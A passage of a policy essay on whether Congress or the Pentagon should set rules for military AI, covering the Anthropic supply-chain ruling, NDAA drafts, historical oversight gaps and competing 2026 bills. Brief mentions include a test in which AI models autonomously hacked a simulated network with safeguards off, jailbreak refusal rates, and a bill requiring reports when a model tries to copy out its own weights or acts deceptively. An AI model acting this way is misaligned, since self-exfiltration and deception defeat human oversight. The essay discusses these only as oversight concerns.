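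In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the verbs around "manipulate," such as "sabotage," limit it to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, similarly complains about the uncertainty for contractors. Henderson's reading seems closer to what Congress had in mind in 2018. The majority's reading is defensible on the words alone, but it lets the secretary use a law against sabotage to win contract negotiations.

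Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling still blocks the other measures.

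Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without a person approving the target. Even if Anthropic finally won and could keep offering its terms, the department would not have to accept them. A final defeat would make other companies less willing to ask for such terms.

### The House and Senate texts

Both armed services committees addressed military AI in their drafts of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The main provisions, apart from the Senate draft's ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, compare as follows.

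| Subject | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The department, which must revise its policy, including Directive 3000.09, within a year | Congress, which puts detailed requirements into the statute |
| Human role | The policy must preserve "existing human command responsibility" and identify who authorizes, supervises and ends a use of force | Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
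| Control of the weapon | Left to the revised policy | Operators must be able to supervise, intervene and shut the system down, with a fail-safe for manual control |
| AI in planning and targeting | The department must write guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force | Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Review | Left to the revised policy | The existing senior review becomes law, with added criteria for testing |

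The House text covers more kinds of AI. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, so it does not cover software that proposes a list of targets for an officer to approve. The military used a lot of this software in the war with Iran. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said that planners now ask AI which targets to attack, which weapons to use, and how to carry out the strike. He said that ordinary planning involves many specialists who check one another, but that it is almost impossible to learn how a model reached its answer. He called the House provision a "big change."

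An officer who approves a machine's target list makes a decision, but he may exercise little judgment if he has hundreds of targets and little time to review them. The standard of "appropriate" judgment does not address this problem if it applies only to the weapon that carries out the strike. The House text at least requires some rules for the stage at which the AI does most of its work, though the department would decide their content.

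The Senate text is stricter about what it covers. Arms Control Today describes it as an attempt to specify what "human judgment" requires, which the directive left open. A commander's decision to launch would no longer be enough to satisfy the rule, because the operator would also need a way to watch the weapon and stop it. The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

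The committee's text has weaknesses. The committee assigned the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The text does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still excuse a weapon from review. Its protections against domestic surveillance, the subject of one of Anthropic's two refusals, are less specific than those in several stand-alone Democratic bills. In the same text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

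Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told the magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum," but he worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. That is a fair objection to the Senate's approach, since Congress would have to pass another law to change the restrictions. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules expire after one or two years. Bender's worry matters less for the House text, which the department could adjust by itself, but a future secretary could also use that flexibility to weaken the rules.

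The Senate's requirements for weapons and the House's coverage of targeting software do not conflict, and a final bill with both would be stronger than either draft. Neither draft would require Congress to approve a particular weapon or use.

As of early December 2026 neither was law, and negotiators were still writing a combined text. The House deadline may have little effect by the time a bill passes, because it would give the department a year to revise a directive that Trump had told Hegseth to update by early September.

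### A new command, announced before the law

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth told an audience at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, that he was launching an Autonomous Warfare Command. He said it would have "service-like authorities," meaning powers over buying and training like those of the Army or the Navy, and would quickly bring drones and robots into all the armed forces. He said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, not the success of any one type of drone.

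The command does not yet exist in law. The department plans to ask Congress for the legislation it needs and hopes to establish the command on October 1, 2027 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command under Owen West, who runs the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Hegseth promised a four-star commander soon and began phasing in new career specialties for autonomous warfare in every military department.

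The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft would require a robotics and autonomous systems command, whose responsibilities would include training, doctrine and operations. Hegseth announced his version less than four months later, while the draft was stalled and Congress as a whole had not acted.

Congress and the defense secretary have each acted first in creating a new command. Congress created Special Operations Command in 1986, partly because the Pentagon resisted it, while Cyber Command began with a defense secretary's order. The secretary can appoint a planning team and reorganize careers without a vote in Congress, but he needs Congress to approve a separate budget and the power to buy weapons outside the existing services. Members could therefore make the Senate's rules on human control a condition of the law that creates the command.

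## Why some capabilities got a statute and others did not

Congress passed a law on the atomic bomb within a year of Hiroshima, but it did not require even notice of drone strikes until twelve years after the first one. The table below lists the first use of each capability alongside the first law that dealt with that use.

| Capability | First use | First statute on that use | Years between | What prompted the law | What the law did |
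|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs: who owns and holds them | August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 1 | Peace left the plants and bombs without a permanent owner | Limited ownership to a civilian commission; permitted transfers to the military |
| Nuclear weapons: who may order their use | August 1945 | None | 81 so far | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Collection of international telegrams | 1945 | FISA, 1978 | 33 | Press reports and the Church committee | Limited |
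| Interception of calls and emails without court orders | October 2001 | Protect America Act, August 2007 | 6 | Press exposure, then a surveillance court ruling that cut collection | Permitted |
| Bulk collection of telephone records | May 2006 under Section 215 | USA FREEDOM Act, June 2015 | 9 | The Snowden leak and an appeals court ruling | Limited |
| Armed drones | October 2001 | NDAA for fiscal 2014, December 2013 | 12 | Gaps in the rules on telling Congress about military strikes | Required notice only |
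| Offensive cyber operations | By January 2009, reportedly | NDAA for fiscal 2012, December 2011 | At least 3 | A dispute among agencies over who could conduct them | Permitted |

Some of these gaps depend on where the count starts. The gap for the telephone records program is nine years if the program began with the surveillance court's order, but nearly fourteen if it began with President Bush's. FISA already prohibited the 2001 interceptions, so that row counts the years until Congress changed the law to allow most of them. Executive branch lawyers would put the gap for drones at zero, because they count the 2001 AUMF as permission. The 2013 notice law covers lethal operations with any weapon, so Congress has arguably still not legislated on armed drones specifically. The cyber date rests on press reports that the operation behind Stuxnet began under Bush, and earlier operations may still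 be secret.

The table's seven rows are too few for statistics, and they are not independent, since several came from one president's response to one attack. They also all come from the United States, and an explanation that works there may fail in Germany, where parliament voted on armed drones before the country had any, largely because of its constitutional court and budget rules. A worse problem is that the table can include only programs that somebody exposed or the government acknowledged, and nobody can measure the gap for a program that is still secret.

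With those cautions, the laws that gave the executive branch new permission took about one, three and six years, while those that only restricted it or required notice took nine, twelve and thirty-three.

### Companies and leaks

The government's need for help from private companies explains the surveillance laws of 2007 and 2008 well, because only Congress could protect telephone companies from their customers' lawsuits. It explains little else about which capabilities got a statute. Telegraph companies handed over messages for thirty years on the word of cabinet officers, and no statute followed until the Senate investigated. Customers cannot sue over a program they have never heard of, so the companies' reluctance mattered only after newspapers had exposed the surveillance. The government did not need private companies to keep its bombs or to let its own hackers attack a foreign network,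 yet Congress legislated on both.

Public exposure explains more of the cases. Congress acted one year after Hiroshima, about three years after Senator Church described the telegram program, less than two years after *The New York Times* revealed the interceptions, and two years after Snowden's leak. But newspapers reported drone strikes far from any battlefield for about a decade before Congress passed the notice law, and Congress passed its first cyber statute while most cyber operations were secret.

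The difference may be that the surveillance programs reached Americans at home, while nearly everyone killed by a drone was a foreigner abroad. Nzelibe (2005) argued in *A Positive Theory of the War Powers Constitution* that Congress tends to follow public opinion when it constrains a president's war, and that it has a reason to constrain a war that is unpopular. If he is right, a leak produces a restrictive law only when voters dislike what they learn, and few Americans objected to drone strikes on suspected terrorists.

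### Older laws, and who has to accept the new reading

Executive branch lawyers relied on existing statutes for drone strikes and the bulk collection of telephone records, and for a time they also used the 2001 AUMF to justify the interceptions. This best explains the long gaps in those rows. An administration that can already cite a law has no reason to ask for another, and members of Congress who dislike its interpretation of that law have to pass a bill to change it.

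An agency can stretch an existing law only while other agencies tolerate it. Cyber Command also had an older provision to cite, the exemption for traditional military activities. *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare*, by Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues, describes how the CIA responded that cyberattacks outside war zones were covert action and therefore the CIA's responsibility. The State Department reportedly feared a backlash from countries whose servers the military would touch. The executive branch did not settle the dispute, so the Pentagon stood to gain from a statute.

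Presidents have relied mainly on the Constitution for authority to launch nuclear weapons, so older statutes do not explain why Congress has not legislated on nuclear launch. Congress could not let that constitutional authority expire.

### Light-footprint warfare

In *The Legal Legacy of Light-Footprint Warfare*, Goldsmith and Waxman (2016) centered their argument about President Obama on low cost and few American casualties. Obama had replaced large deployments with drones, cyberattacks and small teams of commandos. By the end of 2015 he had launched about ten times as many drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia as Bush had, and special operations forces were working in more than 80 countries.

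These methods weaken the political check on a president, because a war fought in secret, from a distance and with few American deaths attracts little attention from voters or Congress. That makes the legal check more important. But Obama's lawyers treated the same features as the reason the 2011 Libya campaign needed no vote in Congress. The campaign lasted seven months, cost more than a billion dollars and involved thousands of flights. Goldsmith and Waxman describe the campaign as the new baseline for what a president may do alone from the air.

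They think this reasoning "probably has matters backwards" as a matter of democratic principle. Light-footprint warfare still kills people and can still damage the country's foreign relations, so the public's inattention is a reason for more formal approval. The 2025 boat strikes bore out their warning when the administration argued, almost entirely on the ground that the drone operators were safe, that the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit did not apply.

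The argument that Congress tends not to legislate when few American troops are at risk fits drones well but not cyber operations. Military hackers in Maryland face even less risk than a drone crew's colleagues on a ship, yet Congress has legislated on military hacking in most years since 2011. Low risk may have helped those bills, because members could grant permission without expecting American deaths. The argument also doesn't explain surveillance law, where the harm was to Americans' privacy. Nor does it explain why Congress has no statute on who may start a nuclear war, which would put huge numbers of Americans at risk.

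### Members who would rather not vote

Members of Congress also have selfish reasons to stay silent. Goldsmith told the House in 2021 that some do not want public responsibility for decisions about war, while others find it hard to oppose an operation once troops are in danger. Goldsmith and Waxman saw this reluctance in Congress's failure to authorize the war on the Islamic State, when many members thought a vote could hurt them and would gain them little.

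In 2014, a Republican representative described the attitude in Congress as "Just bomb the place and tell us about it later." *War and Responsibility* (Hulme, 2025) quotes him but argues that avoiding blame gives Congress power. A president who acts alone takes all the blame if the operation goes badly, and members who never voted for it are free to attack him. Presidents therefore seek a formal vote before a large war. For smaller operations they settle for informal encouragement, which lets members press for action without taking responsibility for the result. Hulme compared what members said in foreign policy crises between 1945 and 2022 with how far each crisis escalated, and found that presidents who used force without formal authorization nearly always had substantial support in Congress.

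Hulme's evidence makes it hard to maintain that presidents simply ignore Congress. Whether Congress or the president is leading is less clear from it, since members of the president's party may voice support because he has already made his wishes known. Hulme also concedes that a president may order isolated drone strikes despite outright opposition in Congress, and those are the cases where a new weapon matters most.

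The 2026 war with Iran is a harder test of Hulme's theory, because President Trump began it without a vote and it went on for months. In June the Senate passed a resolution against the war, 50 to 48, on its tenth attempt, according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). A month later, as the war escalated, the House passed another resolution but the Senate rejected a similar one, as Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reported. Hulme could answer that the Senate's earlier refusals to pass a resolution were the informal support his theory calls for. But on his account, a president who wanted cover for a war of this size would have asked for a vote first.

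Blame avoidance explains the table's two weakest rows, drone strikes and nuclear first use. Voting on a law for either would make members share responsibility for the killing if they approved it, or for an ally's defeat if they refused. Blame avoidance does not explain FISA. Voting to restrain an agency after a scandal is safe, and the bill passed the Senate almost unanimously. Cyber operations fall in between, because Congress granted those powers in the yearly defense bill, where a single vote covers hundreds of unrelated provisions and no member has to defend any one of them.

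None of the five explanations covers every case, but two of them together come close. Congress legislated either when part of the executive branch wanted and needed a law, or when a leak showed Americans that the government had been collecting their communications. The first condition held when the Army drafted its own atomic energy bill in 1945, when the Bush administration needed new surveillance authority in 2007, and when Cyber Command needed its dispute with the CIA resolved. The drone program met neither condition, and it got the weakest law. This account was easy to fit to six laws, so it proves little until it is tested on a new case. The August 2026 program for private hackers may provide one if companies refuse to join without immunity from lawsuits.

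### Which committee writes the law

The five explanations leave out the division of work inside Congress, which Hathaway and colleagues describe. In 2020 and 2021 they interviewed current and former lawyers and staff from Congress and the executive branch, most of them anonymously, and sought more than one source for any significant claim. They concluded that Congress now receives a good deal of information about drones, commando raids and cyberattacks, but in separate streams that are rarely combined.

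The foreign relations committees, which handle authorizations for war, are often not told about military or CIA operations. After four American soldiers died in an ambush in Niger in October 2017, senators complained that they had not known what the troops were doing there. According to a former staff member, the Pentagon had sent Congress the information in pieces, under several different programs, but no one was in a position to put them together. The House Foreign Affairs Committee once drew up a huge aid package for Pakistan without knowing about the drone program there. Its chairman, Howard Berman, was eventually told about the program, but he could not tell the committee's other members.

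The study attributes this mostly to Congress. Congress enacted 736 laws in 1979 and 1980, but only 344 in the two years from January 2019. The NDAA is one of the few bills that still passes every year, and the armed services committees write it. They used it to fill gaps in oversight and made themselves the main recipients of the new reports. Republican senators may not sit on both Armed Services and Foreign Relations, and classification rules stop members from telling colleagues what they know. Committees also guard information because it gives them influence. Members seldom complain about missing information because, according to a former staffer, they don't know what they are missing.

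This helps explain why drones and cyber operations got the kinds of laws they did. Observers have called section 1642, the 2018 provision on Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, a small authorization for war in cyberspace, but the committees responsible for such authorizations did not help draft it. Hathaway and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that better sharing might have saved the soldiers in Niger, because commanders rather than committees planned that mission.

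They considered merging the committees into one and rejected the idea. More than a quarter of the Senate sits on Armed Services alone, and no chairman would willingly give up jurisdiction. They propose four smaller changes:

- More members should serve on two of the relevant committees, and each committee's leaders should sit on the others without a vote.
- Agencies should brief committees jointly when an operation crosses their boundaries.
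- Members should be able to share classified information with colleagues who need it to legislate, under defined conditions.
- Committee leaders and their staff should meet regularly in a Congressional National Security Council, modeled on the president's.

The council's main attraction is that Congress could set it up without the president's agreement. But it would need money for more staff, and it would depend on the goodwill of the same chairmen who now withhold information. It would not change any committee's powers, so members would know more about an operation but have no new way to stop it.

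### Whether approval after the fact counts

Some lawyers would object that the table undercounts approval, because Congress can consent without passing a statute on a named capability. The Clinton administration claimed that Congress had implicitly authorized the 1999 bombing of Kosovo by funding it. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote in 1980 that force used by the president alone cannot last without "the acquiescence, indeed the approval, of Congress," since Congress must supply the money. Goldsmith and Waxman concede that in a time of partisan gridlock, broad support in Congress and among the public may matter more than a formal vote, and they note that Obama backed down from bombing Syria in 2013 when the public appeared not to support it.

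*Delegating War Powers* (2024) points out that presidents fought every major American war of the previous sixty years, from Vietnam to Iraq, under power Congress had given them by statute. For those wars, the better criticism is that Congress delegated too much power in terms that were too vague. The war with Iran is a later exception, if it counts as major.

Defenders of quiet committee work can also point to detailed laws that attract little public notice. Goldsmith cites one that lets the Pentagon spend up to $100 million a year on foreign forces that support American commandos fighting terrorism. Hathaway and colleagues treat the program as an example of failed oversight, because the Pentagon briefs only a narrow group of members and staff on it. Both descriptions are fair, because Congress authorized the program and set its budget, but most members cannot find out where it operates.

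Approval after the fact means more when members know what they are approving and can realistically refuse. When Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, members did not know enough about what they were approving, as the appeals court in New York later held. Members who voted on money for the war on the Islamic State knew about the bombing, which was public, but voting no would have meant cutting off forces already in combat. The 2008 surveillance law comes closest to meeting both conditions, because its supporters defended it openly and senators voted separately on whether to strip out the companies' immunity. By then, however, the interceptions were nearly seven years old, and Congress was choosing what to do about them rather than whether to begin.

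The war with Iran may revive the Kosovo argument that Congress consents to a war by funding it. The administration started the war on its own but needed Congress to fund it, ABC13 Houston reported in June. Government lawyers making that argument would have to explain away the resolution both houses had passed against the war.

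## Which AI deployment decisions should need a vote of Congress

The armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from logistics to compiling target lists, and Congress could not vote on every use. It has to choose which deployment decisions, meaning decisions to put an AI system to a particular use or to release it, should require its explicit approval. The history of nuclear weapons, surveillance, drones and hacking suggests six criteria.

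- **The use is hard to reverse.** Nobody can undo a killing, and malicious code can spread far beyond its target, as NotPetya did in 2017.
- **It could start or widen a war.** Presidents used drones to carry the war against al-Qaeda into new countries without a new vote.
- **It removes a human decision to kill.** Members of both parties have agreed on this most easily for nuclear launch.
- **It reaches people inside the country.** Justice Jackson gave presidents the least latitude there.
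- **An older law could be stretched to cover it.** If so, silence in Congress works as permission, as it did with the 2001 AUMF and Section 215.
- **There is time to vote.** A president who wakes the military can wait for Congress, but one whom the military wakes because of an incoming attack cannot.

A technology doesn't need its own vote just because it is hard to reverse and could start a war, since both are true of a cruise missile. Those features justify a vote on the war, which most of the founders thought the Constitution already required. An AI system needs a separate vote when it also takes a decision away from people, affects Americans at home, or falls under a law written without such systems in mind.

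When decisions come too often for a vote, Congress can require notice instead. It can leave details that change with each software update to a department rule, though such a rule lasts only as long as the secretary wants it to. Weighing the criteria takes judgment, and other people could reasonably fill in some of these cells differently.

| Decision | Hard to reverse | Could start or widen a war | Removes a human decision to kill | Reaches people inside the country | Older law could cover it | Time to vote | Best fit |
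|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that choose human targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Vote |
| AI agents that run cyberattacks | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | For the agent, not for each attack | Notice in advance |
| AI analysis of bulk data on Americans | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vote |
| AI agents with authority in command systems | Depends on the order | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes | Before first use | Notice in advance |
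| Compelling a company to supply a model | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | Vote |
| Public release of a dangerous model | Yes, if the company publishes the weights | Indirectly | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Agency rule under a statute |

### Weapons that choose human targets

The case for a vote is strongest for fielding a weapon that finds and attacks people without an operator. No person approves the target, and the weapon's mistakes can't be undone. The Defense Department could field one today without a vote, because Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment and the 2001 AUMF leaves the choice of weapons to the president. Congress would also have time to vote, since such a weapon normally goes through development and testing first.

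Congress would vote on a kind of weapon and its mission, and commanders would still decide on each attack. Gillibrand's bill works this way. It would require the department to get a joint resolution naming the system and the mission for any autonomous weapon not on the bill's list of exceptions, and the permission would expire after three years.

Her exceptions mostly cover defenses that an operator supervises and that attack objects, such as a ship's guns firing at incoming missiles. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself would still need a vote. A rule limited to weapons that target people would require fewer votes. Attacks on tanks also kill their crews, but a tank is a military object wherever it is, while a weapon that targets people has to distinguish combatants from civilians.

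In early tests, the military's Maven targeting software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Those figures are probably well out of date, but they show why members of Congress should see test results from realistic conditions before they vote.

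### Agents that run cyberattacks

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

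American law doesn't distinguish between an agent like this and a team of human hackers. The test in Section 394 is whether the president or the secretary of defense authorized the operation, and the section has no rule about who or what carries it out. A secretary could approve one campaign and let agents choose the servers and methods for months.

A vote on each operation would fail because, as Waxman argues, daily contests inside many networks have no clear starting point, but the first use of an agent does. Gillibrand's bill would require the department to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deploys a category of AI for cyber operations with effects outside its own networks. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours afterward. That would improve on the present rule, under which the committees usually hear about a sensitive operation only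 after it has happened.

Congress should still vote on deploying any AI agent with permission to attack power grids, water systems or anything else that keeps civilians alive. Such an attack could start a war, and the decision to launch one would rarely have to be made within days.

The other bills mostly do not cover cyber operations. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* exempts "cyberspace capabilities" from most of its requirements. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines the use of force as kinetic, which excludes hacking.

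### Bulk data on Americans

The case for requiring a vote on AI analysis of bulk data is nearly as strong as the case for autonomous weapons, even though such analysis doesn't kill anyone or start wars. The president's independent power is weakest at home, and officials have stretched older surveillance law before, as they did with Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that existing surveillance law was not written for AI that can monitor millions of people at once.

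Congress would vote once on a program, naming the kinds of data and the purposes it covers, and judges would decide cases involving individual Americans. An expiry date would force members to reconsider it. Rozenshtein also thinks that AI analysis of public information might be what intelligence agencies need to find genuine threats. If he is right, that favors a vote over a flat ban, because Congress could approve some uses and refuse others.

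Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would forbid the department to monitor people in the United States with AI unless it had an "individualized, articulable legal basis," whatever the source of the data. The department's own lawyers would presumably decide whether it had one, and government lawyers have tended to decide such questions in the government's favor. Schiff's Senate bill would generally require a court order before the department could track a person's location with AI, and would bar it from buying Americans' personal data from brokers.

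Gillibrand's bill lists what AI may not do with information about Americans at home, including mapping their contacts and giving them threat scores. It exempts activity that federal law expressly authorizes, though it is unclear whether the exemption covers the whole list or only the last item. Either way, a new profiling program would need an act of Congress.

All three bills govern the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They don't cover the FBI, which could run the same analysis on data it had bought.

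### Agents in command systems

An AI agent in a command system might reorder fuel or send aircraft toward a border. That range of actions is too wide for one vote to cover, and it would change with every upgrade.

The pace of AI-assisted war is a better reason for Congress to pay attention. Just Security reports that American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. Around the same time, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed 175 people, most of them young girls (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and the most recent reporting is that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Having people in charge did not prevent the strike, and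 a faster pace would have left them even less time to check.

Department rules can set how much time an officer gets for each target and who can switch an agent off, because those rules have to change as quickly as the software does. Congress needs notice before the first deployment and when something goes wrong. Gillibrand's bill would require advance notice for several risky categories of deployment. It would also give a contractor 72 hours to report that a model had tried to copy out its own weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and seven days to report serious deceptive behavior or unauthorized actions. The department would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

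Deploying an agent that could order a strike by itself would amount to fielding an autonomous weapon and should need the same vote. The proposed bans on AI nuclear launch apply this reasoning to the most serious kind of strike. Schiff's bill goes further and forbids removing people from actions critical to "informing and executing" any decision by the president. Read literally, that could cover software that sorts intelligence for him, so the clause probably needs narrowing.

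### Compelling a company to supply a model

When Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, he revived a question from Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which was how much power a president has over private companies without clear authorization from Congress. Congress passed the act long before software companies set conditions on the use of AI models, and Hegseth's threat was never tested in court.

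Officials have already relied heavily on other old laws. Rozenshtein notes that before 2026 the government had issued only one order under the 2018 supply chain law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. In June 2026, according to Just Security, the government used existing export rules to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company then withdrew both models for all users.

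Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, argues that such threats turn a contract negotiation into coercion. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarizes his proposal that Congress set the limits on military AI instead. Rozenshtein would let the company refuse and the Pentagon buy elsewhere, so that neither could force the other into a deal.

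Compelling a company to supply AI should need a vote of Congress, and one general law would be enough. It could set out when the government may compel supply, what it must pay, which uses it may never compel and where a company can appeal. Urgency, the usual argument for acting without a vote, is a weak one here because the department found another supplier within hours. The argument would be stronger if only one company had a model that could do something vital in a war, which is a reason to pass the law before that happens.

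### Public release of a dangerous model

At present, companies decide for themselves when a model is safe to release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's framework, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). The company had first delayed public access and tightened its internal containment. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through.

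Congress would be bad at voting on individual AI model releases. Companies release new models many times a year, the dangerous abilities come in the same product as the useful ones, and each vote would help or hurt a particular company. Congress could instead vote once on a standard for releases and have an agency apply it to each model, as the licensing bills for frontier models propose.

Reversibility depends on how a company releases a model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident, according to Lieu's office. A shutdown order would do little about copies already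 on other people's computers, so any standard should be strictest about published weights.

### Five bills, one of which requires a vote

None of the stand-alone 2026 bills on military AI had become law by early December. They differ most in what they leave to the secretary of defense.

| Bill | What it would forbid | What it would allow on conditions | What Congress would get |
|---|---|---|---|
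| Gillibrand (June) | AI in nuclear targeting and launch; AI profiling of Americans at home; most autonomous weapons | High-risk uses, including cyber operations, after a senior official approves them in writing | Notice 15 days before first use; a vote on autonomous weapons outside the exceptions |
| Schiff (June) | Location tracking without a court order; buying personal data from brokers; AI that infers emotions, religion or politics | AI weapons with a named accountable commander, limits on time, place and targets, and two senior reviews | Reports twice a year |
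| Slotkin (March) | AI nuclear launch; AI monitoring at home without a legal basis; lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment | The same weapons, if the secretary waives the ban for up to a year at a time | Notice within five days of a waiver |
| Kelly, with a similar House bill from Representative Suhas Subramanyam (June) | Nothing outright | Weapons that work without supervision, once the Pentagon's chief of operational testing certifies them | Reports and briefings twice a year |
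| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs (July) | Nothing outright | Lethal use of AI under human oversight, with a check on each target for five years | One report after a year |

Only Gillibrand's bill would ever require a floor vote to approve a weapon. No other senator had joined it when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). The Coons-Reed bill, which the committee preferred, would exempt weapons the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided an operator supervises them continuously and Congress does not object after being notified, Just Security reports. If Congress took no action, the exemption would stand under Coons-Reed, while a weapon that needed approval under Gillibrand's bill would not get it.

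Slotkin's waiver would usefully require the secretary to certify that the weapon makes no more errors than trained people doing the same job. But he could renew the waiver every year, and he would be certifying his own department's figures. A critic named González told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to suggest the proposed legislation would prohibit military use of AI. That criticism is too harsh on Slotkin's other two bans, which have no waiver. Her bill also ties the department to Directive 3000.09 as it stood in January 2023, so the department could not loosen the law by rewriting the directive. The July House bill lacks this protection because it refers to the directive "or any successor regulation."

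Kelly's bill softens its design rules with phrases such as "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design." Its testing requirement is stronger. The department would need a certificate from the testing chief before fielding an unsupervised weapon, and the weapon would need new tests after any significant software update.

Schiff's bill has the most detailed requirements and some of the worst loopholes. It exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, which could include much of the most important software. It also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from the section containing its surveillance bans, and that exemption arguably covers an agent that analyzes location data.

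The July bill, from Representatives Don Beyer (D), Tom Barrett (R), and Sara Jacobs (D), requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal decisions. Because of the "or," an officer watching a screen might satisfy the requirement. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) similarly argues that human control depends on more than who clicks last.

For five years, a less noticed but much tougher clause would require a commander or operator to verify any target with a source or data not generated solely by AI. A weapon that finds its own targets after launch could hardly meet that requirement, so on a strict reading the bill would suspend such weapons until about 2031, apart from the missile defenses it exempts. I doubt that all other members of Congress would read it that way.

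### The case for and against a vote

Rozenshtein gives the best practical reason for legislating, which is that only a statute survives a change of supplier or president. A separate vote on a named use would also show where members stand on that use, which a vote on the whole NDAA doesn't. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly got his language on human responsibility into the Senate draft, then voted against the draft because of its cost and the war with Iran. His vote therefore doesn't show what he thinks of the draft's AI rules.

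The constitutional objection is that Congress would be giving orders in place of the commander in chief. That objection has some force against a law that tells officers how to fight a battle already under way, but much less against a rule on what the department may develop, buy or field, where Congress has express powers. Gillibrand's ban covers development, purchase and fielding as well as use, so most of it falls within those powers. The president's claim is weaker still for domestic surveillance or for taking over a company's product.

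Speed is a good objection to requiring votes on operations, which the time-to-vote criterion already excludes. For the same reason, most of the bills exempt defenses against incoming missiles or treat them specially. A war in which drone software changes every few weeks is a harder case, because a weapon that Congress approved in March could be obsolete by June. Congress could approve a mission and a class of targets rather than a software version, and leave retesting to the department. The July House bill would also produce some evidence by requiring the department to report how far its rules had prevented or delayed the use of force.

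One objection to requiring a vote is that China and Russia will not wait for Congress. Congress could approve a deployment, however, so the drawbacks are delay and the risk of refusal. Congress can act quickly, as it did when it passed the 2001 AUMF three days after the September 11 attacks, though that law's vagueness shows the danger of legislating so fast. Senator Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton also argue that American forces must be able to fight when an enemy disables their AI, according to Kelly's office, so keeping people able to take over has military value. These points don't fully answer the objection. If a rival's autonomous weapons proved decisive, Congress would have done serious harm by taking a decade to decide, as Germany did over armed drones.

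Members of Congress know little about machine learning, and few of them will learn much. But they don't need to understand a model's code to decide whether a machine may kill someone whom no person has chosen, just as they don't need to plan a campaign before declaring war. They do need honest test results, which is a reason to pair any vote with an independent certificate like Kelly's. The bigger danger may be that Congress approves AI deployments too eagerly, since the committees that knew most about nuclear weapons and hacking often pushed for more of both.

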